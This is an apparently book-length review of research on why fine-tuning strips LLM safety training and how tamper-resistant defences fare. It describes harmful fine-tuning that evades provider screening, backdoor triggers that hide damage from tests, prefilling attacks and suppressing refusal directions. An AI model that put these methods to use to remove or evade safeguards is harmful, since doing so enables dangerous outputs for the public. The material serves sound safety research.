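The fine-tuning examples didn't overlap with the test, so the models had learned to comply in general. Meta's safety data for Llama 2 contained about 100,000 samples, and fine-tuning on a tiny fraction of that number undid most of its effect. Removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cost less than 20 cents. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only relatively surface-level changes, which later researchers tested by looking inside the network.

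The altered model still follows instructions, which makes it more useful to an attacker than a base model. The reversed assistant that persona prompts bring out also follows instructions.

The lower half of the table covers fine-tuning by people who meant no harm. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, following the officially recommended procedure for Llama 2. Refusals weakened every time, and other harmless collections left rates between 12% and 24%. The researchers suggested that a network may partly forget old training when it learns something new, or that rewarding only helpfulness in training may make it less cautious. Refusals consistently weakened more in some areas, including malware and fraud, than in others.

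Ordinary developers routinely fine-tune models, and Meta's own guide to Llama 2 encouraged it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a safety-trained model into a tutor for high-school students. The company tests whether the tutor teaches well and trusts the original developer to have handled safety. It discovers that the model's refusals have weakened only when a student gets a dangerous answer, for which the company may be legally liable. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) still lists fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data among the known ways to undermine safety training.

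### Providers that sell fine-tuning

Keeping the weights private didn't protect GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI fine-tuned the model on data that customers uploaded. It screened that data, but as far as Qi and colleagues could tell, their explicitly harmful examples didn't trigger any safeguards. GPT-4 could recognise all of them when asked, so better screening was possible. The researchers then wrote a second set of examples with no toxic content, which neither GPT-4 nor any other screening tool they tried flagged. Fine-tuning on this set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

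A provider can also add its own safety examples to every customer's data. In the researchers' tests, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0% after harmful fine-tuning, and from 31.8% to about 20% after harmless fine-tuning. Both rates were still several times higher than before fine-tuning. The provider can also test the finished model, but an attacker can hide the damage. One altered model gave worst-grade answers to 4.2% of requests in a normal test and to 63.3% when the prompt contained a secret trigger.

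None of these measures is complete, but a provider can combine them. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and expected it to put some fixes in place.

### The argument over open release

When Meta announced LLaMA, it argued that sharing weights would help research. Few people could afford to train or run large models, it said, so few could study them, and this was holding back work on bias, toxicity and false information. By July Meta went further and argued that openness was safer, because many outside developers would stress-test the models and find problems quickly, and its own teams could learn from them and fix the weaknesses.

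Touvron and colleagues also argued that open release would spread expertise beyond a few large companies and let small businesses build on a model they could never have afforded to train. They acknowledged that some people would misuse the model, but thought openness would do more good than harm. Guzman reported that some supporters of open research welcomed the LLaMA leak because they expected it to push developers to create better safeguards.

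The best-known argument against releasing weights came from two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published by Hawley's office as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they accused the company of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of the risks. A company that hosts its model can update it in response to abuse, but a released model, they wrote, "will always be available to bad actors". They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead.

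The senators agreed that full access let outside researchers do things that closed systems made difficult, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. Several of their examples of abuse involved ChatGPT, a hosted model, rather than a model with released weights.

They also pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This compared a safety-trained product with a base model. Meta soon partly answered the criticism when Touvron and colleagues showed that a version of Llama 2 wrote a scam email before safety RLHF and declined afterwards. In October, Qi and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo this kind of safety training.

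The fine-tuning results strengthen the senators' point about recall more than they weaken Meta's point about research. Qi and colleagues could study Llama 2 this way because Meta had released it, and their findings also applied to a hosted competitor. Meta had predicted this kind of outside testing. It had also predicted that it would then fix what people found, but it could do so only in future models.

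### Which limits of RLHF were fixable

In July 2023, before the fine-tuning results, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorted 23 problems with RLHF into two groups. It classed 13 as tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that was no longer RLHF.

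| | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Selecting good evaluators; evaluators' biases; sabotage by evaluators; careless mistakes; missing information; biased data collection | Tasks too hard for people to judge; people can be misled; cost against quality; detail against efficiency |
| Reward model | Difficult and expensive to evaluate | One person's values don't fit a reward function; one function can't represent a diverse society; wrong lessons from correct labels; models exploit flaws in the reward |
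| Trained model | Unstable training; vulnerability to attack, including workarounds; biases from pretraining; loss of variety | Failure in new situations despite correct rewards; incentives to seek power |
| Training both together | Shifting data; overfitting to the reward model | |

The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. They classed prompt workarounds as tractable because known techniques can make a model more robust, but called the case marginal because nobody had managed to guarantee robustness against realistic attacks. Failure in new situations falls marginally on the fundamental side. Broader training data helps, but no finite set of examples covers everything users will type. This is the same problem as the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues had described that month, so one workaround may have both a tractable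 cause and a fundamental one.

Casper and colleagues described web text as a convenient rather than principled starting point for RLHF, because the finished assistant inherits whatever the base model learned from it. The remedy they list for this influence of pretraining is a better base model, a change made before human feedback begins.

They also advised developers to combine several safeguards that fail in different ways rather than rely on RLHF alone. That advice suits a hosted service better than a released model, whose users can switch off any outside filter. The 23 problems did not include the risk that a user might retrain the finished model, which Qi and colleagues demonstrated three months later.

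## 2024 to 2026: why a small change to the network is enough

A few harmful examples could undo safety training that had used about 100,000 examples. From 2024, researchers looked inside the trained models for the reason. Lin and colleagues had already found that a base model and its chat version differ most near the start of an answer.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a similar comparison on harmful requests and found that safety training had mainly changed how answers begin. In what they call *shallow alignment*, the training shifts the base model's probabilities over the first few tokens of an answer enough to start a basic refusal, but changes the probabilities of later tokens little.

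Their measure is the KL divergence between the two models at a single position in the answer:

D = Σ p_chat(v) · ln( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both models see the same request and the same answer up to that position. To keep the arithmetic short, sort the possible next tokens into three groups. Suppose that at the first position the base model starts a refusal with probability 10%, starts to help with probability 60% and does something else 30% of the time, while the chat model's figures are 98%, 1% and 1%. Then

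D = 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.60) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.30) ≈ 2.16

If both models are now given the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the base model might break off with probability 2%, continue with probability 68% and do something else with probability 30%. The chat model's probabilities might be 4%, 66% and 30%. The divergence would then be about 0.008, roughly 270 times smaller than before. Safety training has doubled the chance of breaking off, but the chat model still continues almost exactly as the base model would.

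To measure this on real models, Qi and colleagues collected answers to the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that didn't refuse them. For both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the chat and base models diverged far more on the first few tokens of these answers than on later ones.

The chat models used the same few phrases in most of their answers to the 330 requests. Llama 2 7B chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma used one stock phrase in 96.7%. The researchers then began the base models' answers with such a phrase and let the models continue. Without an added opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Adding "I cannot" lowered that to 16.4%, and a slightly longer apology lowered it to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, the same apology lowered the rate from 85.4%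 to 1.0%.

Pretraining explains this result. In ordinary text, people who start to refuse a request seldom go on to help, and a base model has learned that pattern. So a developer can make a model look safe on plain requests by raising the probability of the first few words of a refusal.

The pattern also works in reverse. In a *prefilling attack*, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it. This is easy with an open-weight model, and Anthropic offered Claude's users a similar feature for steering answers. The chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer. Qi and colleagues trace two other kinds of attack to the same weakness. One uses a computer search to find text that makes a compliant opening likely, and the other samples many answers until one doesn't start with a refusal. They don't claim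 to explain every workaround. Encoded requests, for instance, seem to be a separate problem.

Fine-tuning also mainly affects the opening of an answer. A safety-trained model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer very low probability, so training on that answer produces a high loss at those tokens, and they change the weights most. Over a few training steps on harmful examples, Llama 2 7B chat's probabilities changed most at the earliest tokens, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4%, then 76.4%, then 87.9%.

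### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to the examples a model learns from. People who write example answers for training don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own answers. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely goes on to write anything harmful, so training has almost nothing to penalise after the opening.

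The training objective doesn't require alignment to be shallow. The formula for its optimum applies to the rest of an answer as well as to the whole, so after a harmful opening, the optimal model multiplies the base model's odds of breaking off by exp(reward gap/β). With the earlier gap of 3 and β of 0.5, that factor is 403. If the base model breaks off 2% of the time, the optimal model would do so 89% of the time. But the model can learn this only if harmful openings occur during training. If one answer in 100,000 starts that way, a run of 31,000 answers, one for each of InstructGPT's prompts in that stage, will probably contain none. In that case, shallow alignment is a sign of unfinished training, and more RLHF of the same kind would finish it very slowly.

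Bach, Nguyen and colleagues instead trace the cause to the training loss. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026) argues that all next-token training, including RLHF, gives early positions stronger gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each weight. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive signals from many terms of the loss. Later tokens contribute mainly to their own term, and their signal has to pass through a longer context.

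To locate the unfinished parts, the researchers looked for *base-favoured tokens*, which have a higher probability in the base model than in the chat model. Harmful contexts had about 45 of them at early positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The researchers interpret them as tokens that safety training failed to change, but the definition fits the opposite interpretation better, since a lower probability in the chat model means that training has already made the token less likely. They also used a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of generation.

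Their intervention is more persuasive than the count. While the model was writing, they further lowered the probability of tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the models. This cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 47.5% to 0.2%, and results on most tests of general ability changed little. In effect, they exaggerated the change that safety training had already made and extended it to positions where it had been weak. A version built into the weights by further training was less consistent. Against stronger prefilling attacks, it lowered the success rate from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

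The two explanations can both be partly right, but the data seems to be the more important cause. The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tried had a large effect, even though it changed only the examples and kept the usual next-token loss.

### Teaching a model to recover

In the 2025 version of their paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B chat on what they call safety recovery examples. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request. Otherwise, 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer came in between, and the model had to learn to switch to the refusal. Human writers would be unlikely to supply such text because it is incoherent. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on harmless instructions paired with the original chat model's answers.

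| Attack success rate on Llama 2 7B chat | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changes to how the program samples tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, as intended. Divergence only measures how much the two models differ, so the evidence that the retrained model is safer comes from the attack results. Its general ability hardly changed. It lost about two points on a helpfulness test and stayed level on a broad knowledge test. Its safety training also survived fine-tuning on harmless data slightly better, but fine-tuning on harmful data still undid it.

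Later tests found weaker protection against longer harmful openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested openings of up to thousands of tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 9B chat model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time on each of four test sets. A version trained to refuse partway through an answer refused 47% to 61% of the time, a large improvement but still far below the near-complete protection that Qi and colleagues had measured at 40 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model that Anthropic released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

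Fine-tuning also easily undid the deeper training. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the retrained Gemma model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. An attacker who can supply 100 harmful tokens can usually supply 500, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presented a broader way to deepen safety training. It used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Because each pair contains a complete unsafe answer, this method can lower the probability of harmful text well past the opening of an answer, even if the model would never have written that text. The researchers sorted the pairs from easy to hard and trained in three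 stages, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next.

They tested this on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusals had already been removed. For each token in 200 unsafe answers, they measured how much training had lowered its log-probability. Staged training lowered the total about three times as much as the ordinary method. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average drop was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the ordinary method. These are natural logarithms, so a typical token became about 8,100 and 27 times less probable, respectively.

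Despite such large numbers, prefilling attacks succeeded 15% to 29% of the time, depending on the model, down from 34% to 60% with ordinary training. The measurement used unsafe answers similar to those in the training data, while the attacks used requests from elsewhere. A model can become less likely to give known harmful answers and still give other answers with the same content. Part of the improvement may come from resetting the reference at each stage, which lets the model move further from its starting point. A comparison method with the same resets but random order within each stage left prefilling success at 25% to 43%, so the resets don't explain all of the improvement.

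### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues designed their second remedy for companies that sell fine-tuning. If harmful fine-tuning works mostly by changing the first few tokens, a provider could let customers change the rest of the answer freely and hold the opening close to the original model. Their loss for the token at position t is

(2/β_t) · ln( 1 + exp(β_t · Δ_t) ), where Δ_t = ln p_chat − ln p_new

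Here p_chat and p_new are the probabilities that the original chat model and the model in training assign to that token. The gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2σ(β_t · Δ_t), with the same σ as in the reward model's loss. When training begins, p_chat and p_new are equal, so Δ_t is zero and the multiplier is 1. As training raises p_new above p_chat, Δ_t becomes negative and the multiplier shrinks.

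The coefficient β_t controls how quickly the multiplier shrinks. Once a token has become e² (about 7.4) times as probable as it was in the chat model, the multiplier is 0.90 if β_t is 0.1, but 0.04 if β_t is 2. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Training can therefore change later tokens almost normally, but soon becomes less able to change the opening ones.

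| Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, harmful examples | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, examples with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, harmless summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |

The constrained models learned nearly as much as the others on harmless tasks. Llama 2's summarising score rose to 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 without it. The gap was larger in school mathematics, where its accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

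These results are good evidence that the opening of a response matters, because a strong constraint on just five tokens prevented most of the damage. But the constrained loss helps only when a provider runs the fine-tuning, so a released model needs a safeguard in its weights.

### A wrapper over old abilities

Shallow alignment describes a model's output, but an earlier study of what fine-tuning changes inside a network reached a compatible conclusion. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning usually leaves the abilities from pretraining in place and adds a small amount of processing on top, which they call a *wrapper*. If pretraining taught a network to compute f(x), the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), where g is simple. Someone who sees only the network's output may therefore think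 it has lost the ability to compute f.

The researchers used small networks so they would know exactly what each one had learned. In one experiment they pretrained a network to count letters in a string, with a lot of practice on the letter a and very little on b. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The network could get the right answer by counting a and adding one, without learning to count b.

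Several tests indicated that it did. The fine-tuned network failed when the researchers gave it strings without the fixed difference. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the network's intermediate results. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the network went back to counting a's. Retraining the fine-tuned network to count a's also took less training than teaching a network that had never learned to count them.

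The researchers repeated part of this with language models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, 44% to 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on how they had tried to remove the ability. A comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining wrote them in only 31% of its stories.

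A rule against plot twists is more like a refusal than counting letters is, but these were still tiny models. The wrapper account also has exceptions, because fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation when the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut. Jain and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a developer may accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training a model for an unrelated task, and later experiments support this.

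### Elasticity

A wrapper can come off without the model returning to its original state. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make the stronger claim that further training pulls a model back towards pretraining. They call this *elasticity*, and attribute it to the difference in size between the datasets. Their formula is

|D₁| · Δ₁ ∝ |D₂| · Δ₂

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in KL divergence between the model and each dataset when someone trains it on a little new data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the softer one stretches further. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times larger, a change that moves the model 0.00001 nat from the pretraining data moves it about 1 nat from the alignment data, up to a constant factor.

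The derivation treats a language model as a program that compresses text. If the model gives a token probability p, storing that token takes −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means shorter files. Ji and colleagues represent all possible answers as a branching tree and assume that a larger model can capture more levels of it. They then mix the three datasets in proportion to their sizes and calculate how the model gets worse at compressing the first two as the third grows.

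The theory assumes that the vocabulary has only two tokens, which is a harmless simplification. It also assumes that the new dataset is far smaller than the alignment dataset, which is itself far smaller than the pretraining data. Finally, it assumes that the probabilities of answers in all three datasets follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, so a few answers are very common and most are rare. The paper names this last assumption as the main limitation of the theory.

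Another weakness of the theorem is that it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. A small dataset has little influence in a mixture, but in sequential training the latest data can have an effect far beyond its size, which is how a short period of safety training can change a model's behaviour. So the theorem explains why a small dataset is easy to dilute, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning returns a model to its pretrained behaviour.

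The experiments are informative but not conclusive. In one, the researchers saved several versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each version on text written by another. Training a later version on an earlier version's text always gave a lower loss than the reverse, but sometimes the losses were as close as 0.1719 and 0.1721. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

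In another experiment they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models (sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

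### How refusal works inside the network

The remaining accounts concern a network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept may correspond to a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depends largely on a single direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and that suppressing this direction disables refusal.

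Later work disputes the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages that reviews this research, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that a family of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that a task was beyond the model's abilities or too vague. The sets had different directions, and the safety-related ones were closer to one another than to the rest. Pushing the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. When the researchers suppressed a direction, other components of refusal remained. They propose that refusals share a core and that each category also has its own parts, which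 mainly affect the style of the refusal.

This changes our understanding of how refusal works more than the practical risk, because a shared core is still a small target even if it doesn't account for all of refusal.

Researchers have also studied whether a model that has stopped refusing still represents a request as harmful. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some workarounds suppressed the refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place, so at least some prompts succeed even though the network has correctly classified the request. This helps answer the question that Wei and colleagues couldn't settle in 2023 without looking inside the model.

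Zhang and colleagues used such a signal as a defence. At intervals during an answer, their system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the network's activations there. It stops the answer if a simple classifier, trained on thousands of harmful and harmless conversations, labels those activations harmful. The system stopped nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, with few false alarms. After harmful fine-tuning, it still stopped about 90% of them on Gemma 2 and nearly all on Llama 2. These results show that the activations distinguish harmful from harmless conversations, but not that safety training is the reason, since a model may need that distinction to predict text well. Like any outside filter, the classifier works only while the provider runs the model.

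### What harmless fine-tuning breaks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) test these accounts most directly in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave some Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B chat models extra safety training, then fine-tuned these and the original models on 100 ordinary instructions and answers. The original Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate rose from zero to 85.7% in the version trained on 256 extra safety examples, and from zero to 59.6% in the version trained on about 10,000.

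Many researchers had blamed the damage to safety training on *gradient conflict*, in which certain harmless examples push the weights in a direction that opposes that training. Guo and colleagues therefore used two published methods to select the 100 examples with the least conflict. The rate of harmful answers still reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Conflict made the damage worse in most cases but wasn't necessary for it.

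The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a network to represent harmful content, and safety training teaches it to route those representations to a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs this routing, mainly in the last layers. When they translated the activations at each layer into tokens, the signal for refusal still rose through the network after fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. They also found that fine-tuning made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the last layer's weights, compared with 1.2 times for a control task of answering science questions.

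Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. This proves less than the high figure suggests, because a network computes its next token directly from those activations, so a copy at that point was almost bound to work. The finding that copies at earlier layers restored less is more informative.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Without any retraining, starting the answer with an apology lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety-related representations survived fine-tuning. They may well have, but an apology had the same effect on the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training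 to preserve.

These findings fit the wrapper account well and are compatible with shallow alignment and the refusal direction. Together, these accounts describe where the same small change appears in the answer, which layers produce it, and which activations carry it. In all of them, the change leaves the abilities from pretraining intact.

Elasticity fits the evidence less well. If fine-tuning pulled a model back to pretraining, the model should lose its other assistant habits along with its refusals, since it learned both from small datasets. Yet in the 2023 experiments, models that had lost their refusals still followed instructions. The formula also predicts that alignment based on 40 times as much data should be about 40 times as resistant to change. Guo and colleagues' models with 10,000 safety examples gave harmful answers less often than those with 256, but the difference was only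 26 percentage points on Llama and 5 on Qwen. This comparison is rough because the formula uses a different quantity from the rate of harmful answers. Still, the type of behaviour seems to matter as well as the amount of data.

General ability also fell in these experiments. The original Llama model's score on a broad knowledge test dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 harmless examples, a larger loss than the "mild" one the researchers describe. The Qwen model lost less than 5 points while its rate of harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, so it gives clearer evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. Neither model had more than 8 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether much larger models behave the same way. Their extra safety training also didn't include RLHF with a separate reward model.

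These explanations lead to different remedies. Qi and colleagues want safety training to reach further into the answer, and Guo and colleagues want to spread it more deeply through the network. Jain and colleagues call for methods that remove unsafe abilities instead of hiding them. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data so that the model has less harmful behaviour to return to, but warn that this is expensive.

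## 2024 to 2026: hardening safety training against changes to the weights

If refusals depend on a small change to the network, a developer who releases the weights has to make that change hard to reverse, so that the safeguard still works after someone trains the model further. In 2024 researchers proposed several ways to do this. One simulates such further training while the safeguard is being trained, another disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers, and a third teaches the model to refuse while an adversary disturbs its activations.

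### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to be robust. At each step of a second stage, the training program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data as an attacker would, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. Training tries to minimise

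λ₁ · average over attacks of L_safe( attack(θ) ) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_safe is high when the attacked copy is dangerous. L_keep is the usual next-token loss on harmless text, plus a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

TAR treats the simulated attack as a fixed displacement of the weights. It computes the change that would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original. An exact calculation would take far more computation, because it would have to trace each original weight's influence through every step of the simulated fine-tuning.

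The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by making the attacked copy uncertain about dangerous text than by making the attacker's own loss as high as possible. Models trained to maximize that loss learned to make it rise sharply for a few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p · ln p, summed over the possible next tokens. Entropy is high when the copy is close to guessing. With four possible tokens, a model that gives each one 25% has an entropy of 1.39, while a model that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17.

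Their main test measured knowledge rather than refusals, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after 26 fine-tuning attacks. With four other defences, it ended between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over three versions of the experiment.

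The effect on refusals was much smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful test prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% of the time on the ordinary chat model. The TAR model's score for conversation quality had fallen from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

### Scrambling harmful activations

Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, therefore targeted the activations that the network needs to write the answer, whatever prompt led to it. In their method, circuit breaking, a program trains the model on two sets of text. On harmful answers, the activations should end up pointing in a direction unrelated to their original one. On ordinary conversations and existing refusals, they should stay where they were. The loss is

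a · max( 0, cos( h₀(x), h(x) ) ) + b · ‖ h₀(y) − h(y) ‖

where x is harmful text, y is text to preserve, and h₀ and h are the activations of the original model and the model in training. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The maximum removes any reward for pushing them further apart than that. During training, a falls from its starting value to half of it while b rises from zero to the same level, so the emphasis moves from scrambling to preservation.

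Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers, because a harmful request already pushes a safety-trained model toward refusing. They wanted the training to act on the activations that occur after the model has failed to refuse.

Circuit breaking reduced Llama 3 8B's average rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine of which used an attack. For prefilling attacks the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, so circuit breaking seems to protect the later part of an answer that shallow alignment leaves exposed. The model's conversation quality score hardly changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

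Zou and colleagues described their method, circuit breaking, as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. They tested it with attacks on prompts and activations. When Tamirisa and colleagues instead fine-tuned a circuit-broken Llama 3 8B, harmful prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time, more often than on the ordinary chat model after the same fine-tuning. The ability was therefore still there, or at least easy to restore.

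### Refusing while an adversary interferes

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) started from the wrapper account of fine-tuning, which holds that safety training hides unwanted abilities without removing them. They reasoned that adversarial changes to the network's internal activations could bring out those abilities during training, so that the training could counter them.

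Think of the network as two parts, f and g. The first turns a prompt x into activations, and the second turns those activations into an answer. For each harmful request, a program looks for a disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer likely. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway:

- the adversary chooses δ, no larger than ε, to minimise L( g( f(x) + δ ), harmful answer )
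- the model's weights change to minimise L( g( f(x) + δ ), refusal )

L is the loss for predicting the given text. The limit ε keeps the disturbance small enough that the model has a chance of resisting it. In earlier versions of the method, the adversary only pushed the model away from the right answer. Training with an adversary that aims at a specific harmful answer worked about as well against some attacks and much better against others.

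On Llama 3 8B, this training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 6.8%, while additional ordinary refusal training cut it to 13.5%. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The method used about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, far less than the 6,558 times that a rival method needed on Llama 2 to search for adversarial text. Sheshadri and colleagues could still write successful attack prompts by hand. They also estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful had failed, so the real success rates may be lower.

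The study also reports that models needed more examples to relearn knowledge that this training had helped remove. It tested refusals using prompts, without changing the weights.

### Other researchers repeat the tests

In December 2024, Princeton and Google researchers published the first version of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined two of these claims. They tested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise. They used the models that the developers had released and only the kinds of attack that the developers said their defences could resist.

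Running the same attacks several times broke both defences. The RepNoise code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most successful run in some configurations left the model about as harmful as an undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had reportedly failed or only partly succeeded. In each case, the most successful of five runs restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions to over 60%, close to the original model's score. The developers' published results were within the range of the new ones, but did not show the most successful runs, which are the ones that matter to an attacker.

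An attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack works 30% of the time, the defence will usually pass a single test, but five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. According to an appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), the RepNoise defence could survive an attack with one random seed and fail against it with another. Because of this sensitivity, the paper's main results were not averaged over seeds.

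Switching to widely used training software also made the attacks more reliable, as did slightly changing the training configuration. In the attacks that TAR had resisted, the first fine-tuning steps produced extremely large updates. Qi and colleagues suspect these updates damaged the model and made the attacks look unsuccessful. Fine-tuning without that early instability recovered most of the knowledge every time.

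The original TAR paper also obscured a weakness by averaging its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same data. Two others used a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a few added parameters, and both largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 27% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 29.7%. That looks like near-total success, but anyone who used the method that takes less compute would get the knowledge back.

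The format of the questions also affected the result. The first released version of TAR scored near 25% when the evaluation compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45%, without any tampering, when the researchers asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. An updated version fixed this but became overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

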